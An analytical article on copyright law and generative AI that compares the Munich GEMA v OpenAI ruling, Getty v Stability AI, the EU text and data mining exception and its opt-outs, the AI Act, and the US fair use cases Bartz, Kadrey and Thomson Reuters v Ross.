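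Both studies make sweeping claims by either side hard to defend. A developer cannot truthfully say that its model's weights hold only general patterns if the model can reproduce a novel from its first few words. Rightsholders cannot assume that a model that memorized *Harry Potter* also memorized a little-known novel. Cooper and colleagues expect this to cause trouble for American class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of thousands, because the same model may have memorized the members' books to very different degrees.

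### Getty Images v Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an AI model that generates images, was not an infringing copy. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. Many commentators have since contrasted the two rulings.

Getty had dropped most of its copyright case by the end of the trial. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* reports that Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped its training claim. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty also dropped its claim about the images users generated, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

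That left a claim for secondary infringement. Under British law, a company can be liable for importing, possessing or dealing in an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. The provisions fit a trader who imports pirated books. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made the model's weights in the United Kingdom (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

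The judge agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded model can qualify. But she held that the model also has to be a copy, and that it was not enough that Stability had copied photographs while making it. According to the passage that the law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes, the weights at the end of training store none of the photographs and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

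This sounds like OpenAI's defense in Munich, and TechnoLlama sees a huge disagreement between the courts. Differences in the evidence explain much of it. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stores any of its photographs. Getty's case rested on how Stability had made the model, so the English judge never had to decide what follows if someone proves that a model has memorized a photograph. The Munich judges had evidence that the model had reproduced nine lyrics in answer to plain questions.

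The courts are closer on the law than their results suggest. The Munich judges required proof that the lyrics were still in the model, and did not hold that a model becomes a copy of everything in its training data either. They could also reach the question more easily, because OpenAI was running its models on servers in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany, so GEMA did not have to rely on rules about imported articles.

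One legal difference remains, which is that the English judge treated learned patterns and stored copies as alternatives, while the Munich judges accepted that a pattern can be a copy if it is specific enough to reproduce the lyric. The 2025 English judgment does not show whether an English court that faced proof of memorization would keep to that distinction or find that the weights do store the work in that case.

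Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week. Getty did not base its case at trial on stored photographs, so the appeal is more likely to clarify what "infringing copy" means in British law than to decide whether memorization creates one.

### The American view

The American Copyright Act's definition of copies resembles the German one. Copies are material objects in which a work is "fixed by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a model that has memorized all or a substantial part of a work may be, or contain, an infringing copy.

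The US Copyright Office took a similar position in its May 2025 report on AI training. In its view, the answer depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work. If it has, copying the weights can infringe the reproduction right, even if the company copying them took no part in the training. The Office's reports do not bind courts, but its approach, like the Munich court's, requires examining each work and each model separately.

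Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, are less sure that the statute gives an answer. They write that copyright law has never had to decide whether something that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it, and that the legality of many models may depend on the answer. They predict that American courts, under current law, will most likely take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright suits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

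Under this functional test, "Atemlos" would probably count as a copy, since a plain request for the lyrics was enough to reproduce them. A book that the model reproduces only after thousands of attempts probably would not. The test would supply the threshold that the Munich judgment lacks, based on effort rather than a fixed probability.

Calling the weights a copy would also have a different effect in the United States, where the developer could still argue fair use. Cooper and colleagues expect that argument to differ from the one about copies made during training, especially for open-weight models, because releasing the weights also gives the public the memorized text. American judges have had little occasion to consider this. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* failed to show that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

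### If a filter blocks every output

A developer can add a filter that compares each answer with protected texts and blocks any match before it reaches the user. The filter does not change the model's weights. Perhaps the hardest question the Munich ruling raises is whether the model would still infringe if the filter worked perfectly and no user ever saw a line of "Atemlos".

The Munich judges wrote that a reproduction can be hard to perceive, and that a copy exists even if only someone with special knowledge or full access to the weights could extract it. A work that nobody can reach may not be available to the public, but public availability concerns a separate right. The judges did not need this part of their reasoning, because the nine lyrics had been easy to extract. They also acknowledged that a leading German commentary takes the opposite view.

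The developer's best argument draws on another passage of the same judgment, where the judges explained why the law lets companies copy works for text and data mining. They reasoned that copies made only for analysis do not harm an author's interest in exploiting the work. A developer could say the same of memorized text that the model never outputs. Copies made for analysis are still reproductions, though, and they are lawful only because an exception covers them. The argument therefore supports extending an exception to filtered models, but it does not show that their weights contain no copy.

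American courts might decide the other way. If a work counts as copied only when it is straightforward to extract, an effective filter could mean there is no copy. Oddly, the same weights could then be lawful behind one company's filter and infringing once someone published them without it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that, in a technical sense, a copy may exist in a model even if nobody has a practical way to extract it.

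Actual filters are imperfect. Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about their results in September 2025, and their method still worked on some of the systems in December. Blocking can still change a lawsuit, as it did in London, where Getty dropped its claim about outputs but kept arguing about the model itself.

A good filter would also deprive a claimant of the kind of evidence that decided the Munich case. Researchers can detect memorization in other ways, for example by measuring the probability a model assigns to each successive token, but they need access to those probabilities. GEMA anticipated this difficulty and argued that the technical processes are entirely within OpenAI's control, and that a court should presume storage when a system has received a text in training and later reproduces it. The judges did not have to rule on such a presumption, and it would be of little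 use against a model that doesn't reproduce the text. The claimant would then need a court order for access to the weights.

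## The European exception for text and data mining

Even if a model's weights contain a copy of "Atemlos", the copy is lawful if an exception covers it. For AI companies in Europe, the main candidate is the TDM exception in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which Germany adopted as § 44b of its Copyright Act. A program that searches 10,000 medical articles for a drug's side effects has to copy them first, and without the exception each copy could need a license.

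### The conditions

Anyone may use the exception, including a company that wants to make money, but four conditions apply:

- **Lawful access.** The work must be lawfully accessible, for example on an open web page or through a paid subscription.
- **Purpose.** The copying must serve text and data mining.
- **Deletion.** The directive lets a company keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. The German provision says outright that the company must delete them when it no longer needs them for that purpose.
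- **No opt-out.** The rightsholder must not have reserved the use. For works that are available online, German law recognizes only a machine-readable reservation.

The exception provides no payment for authors, so an author who wants to be paid for mining has to opt out and then offer a license.

Article 3 of the directive contains a separate exception for scientific research, which is § 60d in the German act. It covers research organizations and institutions such as libraries and museums. Rightsholders cannot opt out of it, and researchers may keep their copies, for instance to let others verify the results. According to LG München I, OpenAI argued in Munich that its whole group of companies counted as a research organization because it did scientific research and its parent company was not profit-oriented. The judges disagreed, so OpenAI had to rely on the general exception and meet its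 conditions.

### Kneschke v LAION

German courts first applied these rules to AI in a case about a single photograph. LAION, a German nonprofit, publishes datasets for training image models. Its best-known dataset provides links to almost six billion images and a short description of each, but does not contain the images themselves. To build it, LAION downloaded each image and used software to check whether the description matched. In 2021, it downloaded a watermarked picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. Kneschke sued over the copy LAION made for this check.

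The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. Revera's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes the ruling as the first major decision in the European Union on AI and text and data mining. The court relied on the research exception. It reasoned that building a dataset can be scientific research if others can use it to gain new knowledge, and that LAION had no commercial purpose because it gave its dataset away. The court applied the exception even though companies also use the dataset to develop commercial products.

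Kneschke appealed, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him on 10 December 2025, a month after the Munich judgment. The appeal court went further than the lower court by holding that the general TDM exception also covered the copy. This makes the ruling more useful to AI companies, because few of them could qualify as research organizations. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

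Both Hamburg decisions concern how a dataset was made. LAION's software compared a picture with a caption and recorded whether they matched, which is clearly analysis. The judges did not have to consider whether a trained model had kept the photograph, so their rulings are compatible with the Munich court's decision about lyrics.

### The Munich court's three phases

The Munich judges divided the creation and use of a language model into three phases and asked separately whether the exception applied to each. They used "pre-training" to mean preparing the dataset, whereas engineers use the word for the main training run.

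| Phase | What happens | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the dataset | Software converts web pages to text, splits the text into tokens and gives each token a number | Yes, in principle |
| Training | The model analyzes the data and adjusts its weights | Not to a work that remains in the model |
| Use | The model answers users' prompts | No |

According to De Bandt, the court found that the copies made to build a training dataset serve only the later analysis and do not affect the author's ability to exploit the work. The copies do not replace sales, since people do not read the lyrics in a training file instead of buying a songbook.

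For the training phase, the judges considered the purpose of the memorized copy. An analysis of "Atemlos" might show that certain words often occur together or that German choruses tend to rhyme, and the model can store such information without storing the song. A copy of the whole lyric in the weights is not a step toward that analysis, and it affects the author's interests because the company can use the model to supply the lyric to others. The author receives no payment for this under the exception. The judges also refused to apply the exception by analogy, which German courts sometimes do when a statute has an unintended gap. According to Grünecker, they reasoned that training that memorizes works goes beyond what the legislature meant to permit.

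The third phase needed little discussion. A chatbot that writes out a chorus for a user is not analyzing anything.

OpenAI had offered three arguments for a wider reading. It argued that an April 2018 European Commission paper on AI policy showed that lawmakers knew about the mass use of data for training and created the exception partly for that reason. It cited the directive's preamble, which mentions the development of new applications and technologies. And it compared the model's analysis of a text to a person reading a book, which copyright does not restrict.

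The first two arguments are good evidence that the exception covers training in general, which the judges accepted, but they do not show that lawmakers wanted to allow a permanent copy of a complete work. The comparison with reading assumes the model keeps no copy, so it fails if the court was right that the weights contain one.

### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union can now interpret the exception for all member states. The case involves Like Company, which owns a free, advertising-funded Hungarian website about Lake Balaton. On 21 July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the chatbot's reply included details that were not in the article, such as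 the dimensions of a special pool and the objections of critics.

Like Company sued Google over the use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, a right related to copyright that the 2019 directive created for the online use of press publications. It told the Court that it does not claim copyright in the articles themselves. The case raises questions about AI training because the TDM exception limits both copyright and the press publishers' right.

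On 3 April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to Luxembourg. They can be put this way:

1. Does a chatbot make a publisher's article available to the public when its answer partly matches the text?
2. Is training a language model a reproduction?
3. If it is, does the TDM exception cover training on lawfully accessible material?
4. Is the chatbot's provider responsible for a reproduction when an answer contains all or part of an article?

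At the Court's hearing on 10 March 2026, Google's lawyers argued that Gemini does not store or reproduce protected articles (Preiss, 2026, *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*). Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller, then expected Advocate General Szpunar's opinion on 3 September, but he delivered it on 3 November.

Szpunar's other reason for advising the Court not to answer the second and third questions was his conclusion that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so it falls outside the right Like Company relies on. This reason is more damaging to press publishers than the missing evidence about Google's training data, because better evidence would not overcome it. They would have to sue over training as copyright owners.

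On the substance of the two questions, he argues that the wording, context and purpose of the exception all support applying it to training language models, and that the three-step test does not require a different result. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits he set. A developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical barriers, and it must respect valid opt-outs.

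The rest of the opinion concerns answers that a chatbot writes from pages it has just retrieved. Szpunar stressed that the publishers' right protects how an article is written, not the facts in it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would find a relevant reproduction if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognizably and extensively that the user no longer needs the original. If this happens systematically, the chatbot also makes the article available to the public. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet this test, so Like Company could lose even if the Court adopts the opinion in full.

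The opinion was bad news for Google on chatbot answers but very favorable to it on training. Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for the company.

The judges are deliberating and have not set a date for the judgment. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) predicted in July 2025 that a ruling would not come before 2027, which now looks right. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) write for a group of independent scholars and urge the Court to be cautious.

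### Does the exception cover generative training?

Some legal scholars think the exception never applied to generative models. They argue that lawmakers wanted to let people discover information hidden in data, such as a trend in medical records, whereas a company training a chatbot wants the quality of the writing itself, so that its product can write the same way. In July 2025, Verfassungsblog described the question as unsettled. Meese reads the Munich judgment as applying the exception to compiling the dataset but not to the training that follows.

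The directive's wording is a problem for this view. It lists patterns and correlations among the kinds of information that text and data mining can generate, and a language model learns correlations when it learns which tokens tend to follow which others. The Hamburg Regional Court saw no convincing distinction between information hidden in data and the content of a work. It also noted that the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. The later act cannot prove what lawmakers intended in 2019, but it does show how they understood the exception five years later.

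The European Commission has taken the same side, with its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen insisting that the exception covers AI training, according to CEPA, an American policy institute. CEPA also reports that the European Parliament is exploring whether to make developers license copyrighted content. The scholars' argument may therefore be stronger as a case for changing the law than as an interpretation of it.

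The Munich court takes a middle position, that the exceptions cover training but not a memorized work. The IPKat blog post *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test)* (2025) defends a related position, that the exceptions by their own terms do not allow all unlicensed AI development. The deletion condition is the best support for the Munich result. A company may keep its copies only while it needs them for mining, and mining ends when training ends, but a lyric in the weights stays there for as long as the company runs the model. OpenAI replied that this is still a limited period, because every model eventually goes out of service. But a model that is answering users' questions is no longer mining its training data, so its time in service is the wrong measure of how long the company may keep the copies.

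OpenAI argued that an exception for training must cover any copies that training produces. This argument has practical merit because developers cannot fully prevent memorization or know in advance which of millions of texts a model will memorize. Under the Munich court's reading, a company can meet every condition of the exception and still find afterwards that its model infringes. That risk may limit the exception's usefulness for large models.

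This objection is strongest against the court's suggestion that training might be unlawful altogether as long as memorization cannot be prevented. It is weaker if only the memorized works fall outside the exception, because the company could then, in principle, keep its model and license those works or remove repeated copies from the next dataset. Songs and famous novels are far more likely to be affected than ordinary web pages. This could still be expensive, since OpenAI told the court that it cannot make a finished model forget a particular text.

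Atilla-Aydın argues that copying data to train a model is text and data mining, and that memorization is an unintended error which the law could cover under a second exception, for the incidental inclusion of a work in other material. The standard example is a painting that happens to hang in the background of a film scene. The Munich judges rejected this defense because they found no main work, but the EU provision requires only "other material", so a higher court could be more lenient on that point. It would be harder to argue that a complete chorus is incidental when the model supplies it on request.

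Szpunar's opinion does not necessarily contradict the Munich result. He says the exception permits training as a general rule, and the Munich judges agree about models that do not memorize. The two would conflict only if the Court of Justice held that the exception also covers the works a model retains. On the wording alone, the Munich court has the better argument about those works, mainly because the exception limits how long a company may keep its copies.

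### What counts as an opt-out

If the appeal court in Munich extended the exception to memorized lyrics, OpenAI would not automatically win, because the court would then have to decide whether GEMA had validly opted out. The first judges did not have to answer that question.

Website operators usually opt out with a file called robots.txt, which specifies the pages that visiting programs may collect. OpenAI argued that this file is the accepted market standard and that the makers of its training datasets had followed it. GEMA instead published a reservation for its whole repertoire on its own website, and from 2023 its license terms required the online services that use its music to declare one too. OpenAI objected that GEMA's notice was not machine-readable, that GEMA lacked the authority to issue it, and that a collecting society has to supervise its own licensees.

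Courts have considered whether an opt-out written in ordinary sentences can be machine-readable. The photo agency in *Kneschke* had banned automated programs from its website, but only in its terms of use, in plain English. The Hamburg Regional Court did not need to rule on this notice but was inclined to accept it. It thought it would be contradictory to let companies build ever better language models under the exception and then excuse them from using such models to read an opt-out. The Higher Regional Court decided the point against Kneschke because he had not shown that the technology available in 2021 could recognize an opt-out in that form.

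Szpunar takes a similar approach. He accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, a label that website operators can add to that file to keep their pages out of Google's AI training. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar thinks terms of use can also be enough if current crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, understand them reliably. The same sentence in a site's terms could therefore have had no effect in 2021 but be binding in 2026. This is reasonable, since the rule depends on what a machine can read, but a court has to determine what the technology could do on the day each copy was made.

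Timing could also hurt GEMA. In May 2022, its members gave it the power to declare opt-outs, but OpenAI says most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. GEMA would be in a better position on GPT-4o, whose training data is more recent.

A deeper difficulty with robots.txt is that it protects a website, not a work. A lyricist has no control over the robots.txt file of a fan page that has posted the words of "Atemlos" without permission. Meese notes that the lyrics in the Munich case were not freely available online, or at least not with the rightsholders' consent. Such pages arguably do not offer lawful access, which would put them outside the exception, but Szpunar's limit concerns obviously illegal sources, and a court might not consider an ordinary lyrics page obviously illegal. The Munich court had an easier case in *GEMA v Suno*, where it found no lawful access because Suno had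 circumvented YouTube's download restrictions.

In the Meta-funded policy paper *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise but says that it works only if reservations are standardized and machine-readable. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect one such reservation, a common robots.txt signal against AI training, although it will not stop a chatbot from retrieving a page to answer a question.

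Better signals alone would not give authors any income. An opt-out is worth money only if the developer wants the work enough to pay for it and the author can afford to refuse. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticizes Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain with a company like Google. Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. A small news site that depends on Google for readers may have the right to opt out but be unable to risk using it.

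### What the AI Act adds

Rightsholders also need to know whether a developer has respected their opt-outs. Article 53 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives them some help. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Two of its duties concern copyright:

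- The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive.
- The provider must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce the duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

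Szpunar describes the published summary as a way for rightsholders to check whether developers respect their wishes. The summary allows only a rough check, because under the Commission's template developers list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains but need not list individual works. GEMA could learn from it that a developer had collected pages from a lyrics website, but not whether those pages included the lyrics to "Atemlos".

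The Act is also meant to cover training abroad. Copyright is territorial, so a European court does not normally apply European copyright law to copies that a company makes on servers in California. Preiss reported that the judges at the *Like Company* hearing asked whether Google's training outside the Union falls outside the rules. According to the preamble to the AI Act, every provider that offers a model in the European Union should have a compliant copyright policy, wherever it trained the model. The stated aim is to prevent companies from gaining an advantage by training under looser rules elsewhere. A preamble guides the interpretation of a law but does not itself create duties, and a provider could dispute how far Article 53 extends.

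The AI Act does not change copyright law. Providers owe their Article 53 duties to public authorities, and the Commission checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data without examining how it used each work. If a developer ignores an opt-out, the Commission may fine it, but an author who wants damages still has to sue for infringement and prove that the developer copied the work.

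## Fair use in American training cases

American authors have no statutory right to opt out of AI training, so their lawsuits depend on fair use. Courts have so far decided the AI cases on two of the four fair use factors: whether the use was transformative, and how much it harmed the market for the work.

### What *Warhol* changed

The Supreme Court made transformative use central to the first factor in 1994, in a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". In the following decades, many lower courts treated a use as transformative if it gave the original a new meaning or message. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) made it much harder for a use to qualify on that basis.

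In 1981 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of Prince. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use it as the reference for one illustration. Andy Warhol made that illustration and then 15 more pictures from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them, "Orange Prince", on a magazine cover. Goldsmith received no money or credit for the cover.

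The foundation argued that Warhol had turned a picture of a vulnerable person into a picture of an icon. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first factor still favored Goldsmith. Like the foundation, she licensed pictures of Prince to magazines, so both pictures served substantially the same purpose of illustrating a story about Prince. The foundation had also charged for its picture. A new meaning could help a defendant but was not enough on its own.

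Since *Warhol*, courts treat a difference in purpose as a matter of degree and weigh it against the commercial nature of the use. The closer the new purpose is to the original's, the more a commercial user needs another justification for copying. The same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The Court ruled only on the license to Condé Nast, and gave no opinion on whether Warhol could make the pictures or a museum could display them.

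Purposes are harder to compare for a language model than for a magazine cover, because the comparison depends on how broadly a judge describes them. People read a novel for pleasure, and a developer who copies it to calculate how words follow one another has a very different purpose. The two purposes are much closer if the judge describes the developer's as building a machine that writes novels, and *Warhol* does not settle which description is right.

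### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup decided the fair use question by summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial if the important facts are undisputed.

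Alsup followed the logic of *Warhol* and examined each use separately, as the case summary on the legal research site Midpage shows. He held that training was fair use, as was scanning the purchased books, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not.

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" in his summary of the ruling, which Sookman (2025) reproduces. He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer, and wrote that they trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something different" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’*, 2025). The authors objected that Anthropic's models memorized their works. Alsup replied that a person could read the modern classics, memorize them and imitate a blend of their best qualities without infringing anyone's copyright.

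This comparison has the same weakness as the one with a singer who knows "Atemlos" by heart. A reader makes no copies that copyright law recognizes, whereas Anthropic copied whole books repeatedly to prepare and run its training. The comparison may explain why learning from a book should be free, but it does not by itself excuse the copies a company makes in the process. The better argument for Alsup's conclusion is that the training copies served a different purpose for Anthropic than the books serve for readers.

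The authors argued that Claude would harm the market for their books by helping people produce a flood of competing ones. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to more competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors against competition. The authors also claimed to have lost the fees that Anthropic could have paid for a training license. Alsup held that the law does not entitle authors to the market for such licenses.

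He allowed the scans for different reasons. Anthropic had paid for every book, replaced each paper copy with one digital copy that was easier to store and search, and not shared the scans outside the company. He could not call the scanning transformative in the way that training was, because a scanned novel has much the same purpose as a printed one. A company that scanned library books, or kept the paper copies and sold them on, could not rely on the same reasoning.

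#### How much depended on the outputs

The authors did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had placed software between the model and the user to block such text. Petersen (2025), a lawyer at the firm Kilpatrick Townsend, notes that the decision rested on findings that Claude does not reproduce the authors' works in its output or displace demand for them. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed, and that the authors could still sue if that happened.

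Alsup also assumed, for the purposes of his ruling, that each trained model retained "compressed" copies of the books, as the law firm Finnegan points out. He still ruled for the developer, although the Munich judges later found roughly the same thing as a fact about nine song lyrics. Their analysis had to end once they found no exception for such a copy, but an American judge can also consider what the company used it for and whether it harmed anyone.

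*Bartz* thus suggests that, under American law, a model whose filter blocks every output might contain a copy and still be lawful. The ruling does not settle this, because Alsup assumed the copies existed without examining them and had no evidence of a user receiving a book. A developer whose chatbot supplies the words of "Atemlos" to anyone who asks could not use *Bartz* to defend those answers. Even for Anthropic, the facts might look different now, because researchers later extracted nearly the full text of two novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although they had to bypass its safeguards.

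### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled on a suit against Meta by 13 authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had trained its Llama models on their books, and it too had obtained copies from pirate libraries.

Chhabria agreed with Alsup on the first factor. He found the training highly transformative because people use Llama for tasks such as drafting emails, translating and writing code, whereas they read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education. Meta's use was commercial, and the company expected generative AI to earn it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, but he found that this did not outweigh the difference in purpose.

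He then considered three ways in which the training might have harmed the market for the books.

If Llama could reproduce the plaintiffs' books, people might use it instead of buying them. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models do this, and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. That is less than 0.1% of an 80,000-word novel, too little to replace the book.

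The authors argued that they had lost the license fees Meta should have paid to train on their work. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, but the Third Circuit later took a different view of his reasoning.

Under the theory of market dilution, a model might help people produce so many new works that the originals sell less, even if none of the new works copies them. Chhabria thought this argument could often win the case for authors. But the plaintiffs had barely mentioned it and had no evidence for it, while Meta's expert analysis found no effect on the plaintiffs' sales.

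Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but explained at unusual length why developers should not take much comfort in the ruling. He wrote that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and had not built a record to support the right one. The ruling affected only the 13 authors because the case was not a class action. He thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

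The evidence about reproduction is also narrow, because it shows only how little Llama could recite from these plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely, so J. K. Rowling would have had a much stronger claim on this point than Kadrey.

### The dispute over market dilution

Chhabria accused Alsup by name of focusing on how transformative AI is and brushing aside the harm it can do to authors. He called the comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy" because teaching children to write well does not give one person the means to generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

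Alsup's position has a solid basis in copyright law, which protects an author's expression but leaves ideas, plots and genres free for others to use. If a novelist studies a hundred romance novels and then outsells them all, their authors have no claim. It would be odd if they gained one because the competitor used a machine, provided the machine's books copied no protected expression.

Chhabria answers that the infringement at issue is the developer's copying of the plaintiffs' books, not the novels the model generates. The fourth factor concerns the effect of that copying on the market for those books, and its wording does not limit the effect to sales lost to exact copies. The US Copyright Office had accepted a similar theory of dilution a month earlier.

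Chhabria has the stronger argument about schoolchildren, since scale matters when a court measures economic harm. But his theory is hard to prove, because an author has to show that the copying caused the harm, and large numbers of AI novels might have appeared anyway. If AI-written books reduce the sales of a romance series by 10%, and books from a model trained only on licensed and very old works would have reduced them by 8%, the unlicensed copying accounts for only two percentage points of the loss.

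The harm would also vary between authors. Chhabria expected AI-generated books to compete much more with typical romance or spy novels than with Agatha Christie's, although they might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. However, models tend to memorize famous books far more often than obscure ones. A famous author may therefore have good evidence of copying in a model but poor evidence of dilution, and a little-known author the reverse, which makes it difficult for one lawsuit to serve both.

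Chhabria's views on dilution were not necessary to his decision in Meta's favor, so they are dicta, which other courts need not follow. His views help plaintiffs mainly by showing what evidence a sympathetic judge would want to see.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*

The only one of these cases to reach a decision on appeal concerns a much simpler kind of AI, a search engine for lawyers made by Ross Intelligence. A user typed a legal question in ordinary English, and the software searched about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy, and returned relevant passages without writing any text of its own.

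The software first had to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross hired a company called LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos for this purpose. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit's opinion, describes the method:

1. The writers chose a headnote from Westlaw and turned it into a question. For example, a headnote stating that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days would become the question whether a landlord has to do that.
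2. They added four to six passages from court opinions and labeled each one "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
3. Ross converted the memos into a format its software could read and trained the software to find the patterns in them.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas largely left the dispute, including fair use, to a jury. He issued a new ruling before the trial and opened it by admitting that his earlier one was wrong (Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*).

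#### The 2,243 headnotes

Headnotes often follow the opinion's wording closely, so a memo that resembled a headnote might have come from the opinion, which anyone is free to use. Ross's expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose text closely matched a memo question but differed significantly from the opinion. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of those headnotes. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that he saw no need for an expert because he was an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes.

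He also had to decide whether a one-sentence summary of a legal point is original enough for copyright. He compared the editor who writes the summary to a sculptor, who creates by choosing what to cut from a block of marble.

#### The February 2025 ruling

Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* as the first US ruling to reach a conclusion on fair use for AI training data. Judge Bibas found that the second fair use factor favored Ross because headnotes involve little creativity, and the third because Ross's users never saw them. The first and fourth favored Thomson Reuters, and he gave them more weight.

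Under the first factor, he relied on *Warhol*. Ross used the headnotes to build a tool that finds court opinions, and Thomson Reuters uses them to help lawyers find court opinions. Under the fourth factor, he found that Ross had meant to compete with Westlaw and that its copying could harm a potential market for headnotes as AI training data.

Other developers could point out that their products differ from Ross's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) identified the first fair use factor as the likely point of distinction, because a generative model creates new material rather than simply retrieving what exists. Bibas himself noted that the case before him did not involve generative AI. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called Ross's technology a decidedly niche application.

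### The appeal

Ross, which had closed its service in 2021, presented the ruling as a threat to the whole AI industry. At the Third Circuit hearing on 11 June 2026, its lawyer said that the ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026). *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* (Hughes, 2025) reports that Thomson Reuters had described the case more narrowly, telling the court that it differed from other disputes about AI training.

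Ross relied heavily on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the same court had decided in April 2026. UpCodes runs a searchable website of building codes and had published technical standards that legislators had made part of those codes. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, the court decided that this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes is a business and had copied the standards in full. Ross saw a parallel because both companies helped people find the law, although the UpCodes case did not involve AI training.

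An obvious weakness in the parallel is that UpCodes published standards that had become law, whereas Westlaw's headnotes have no legal force. The law firm Sterne Kessler adds that the organization suing UpCodes had failed to prove that it was losing its market, and that Thomson Reuters was better placed to do so. At the hearing, Ross's lawyer conceded that "at some level" Ross's product and Westlaw's were the same to a user. Ritti and Whitford (2026) noted in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw.

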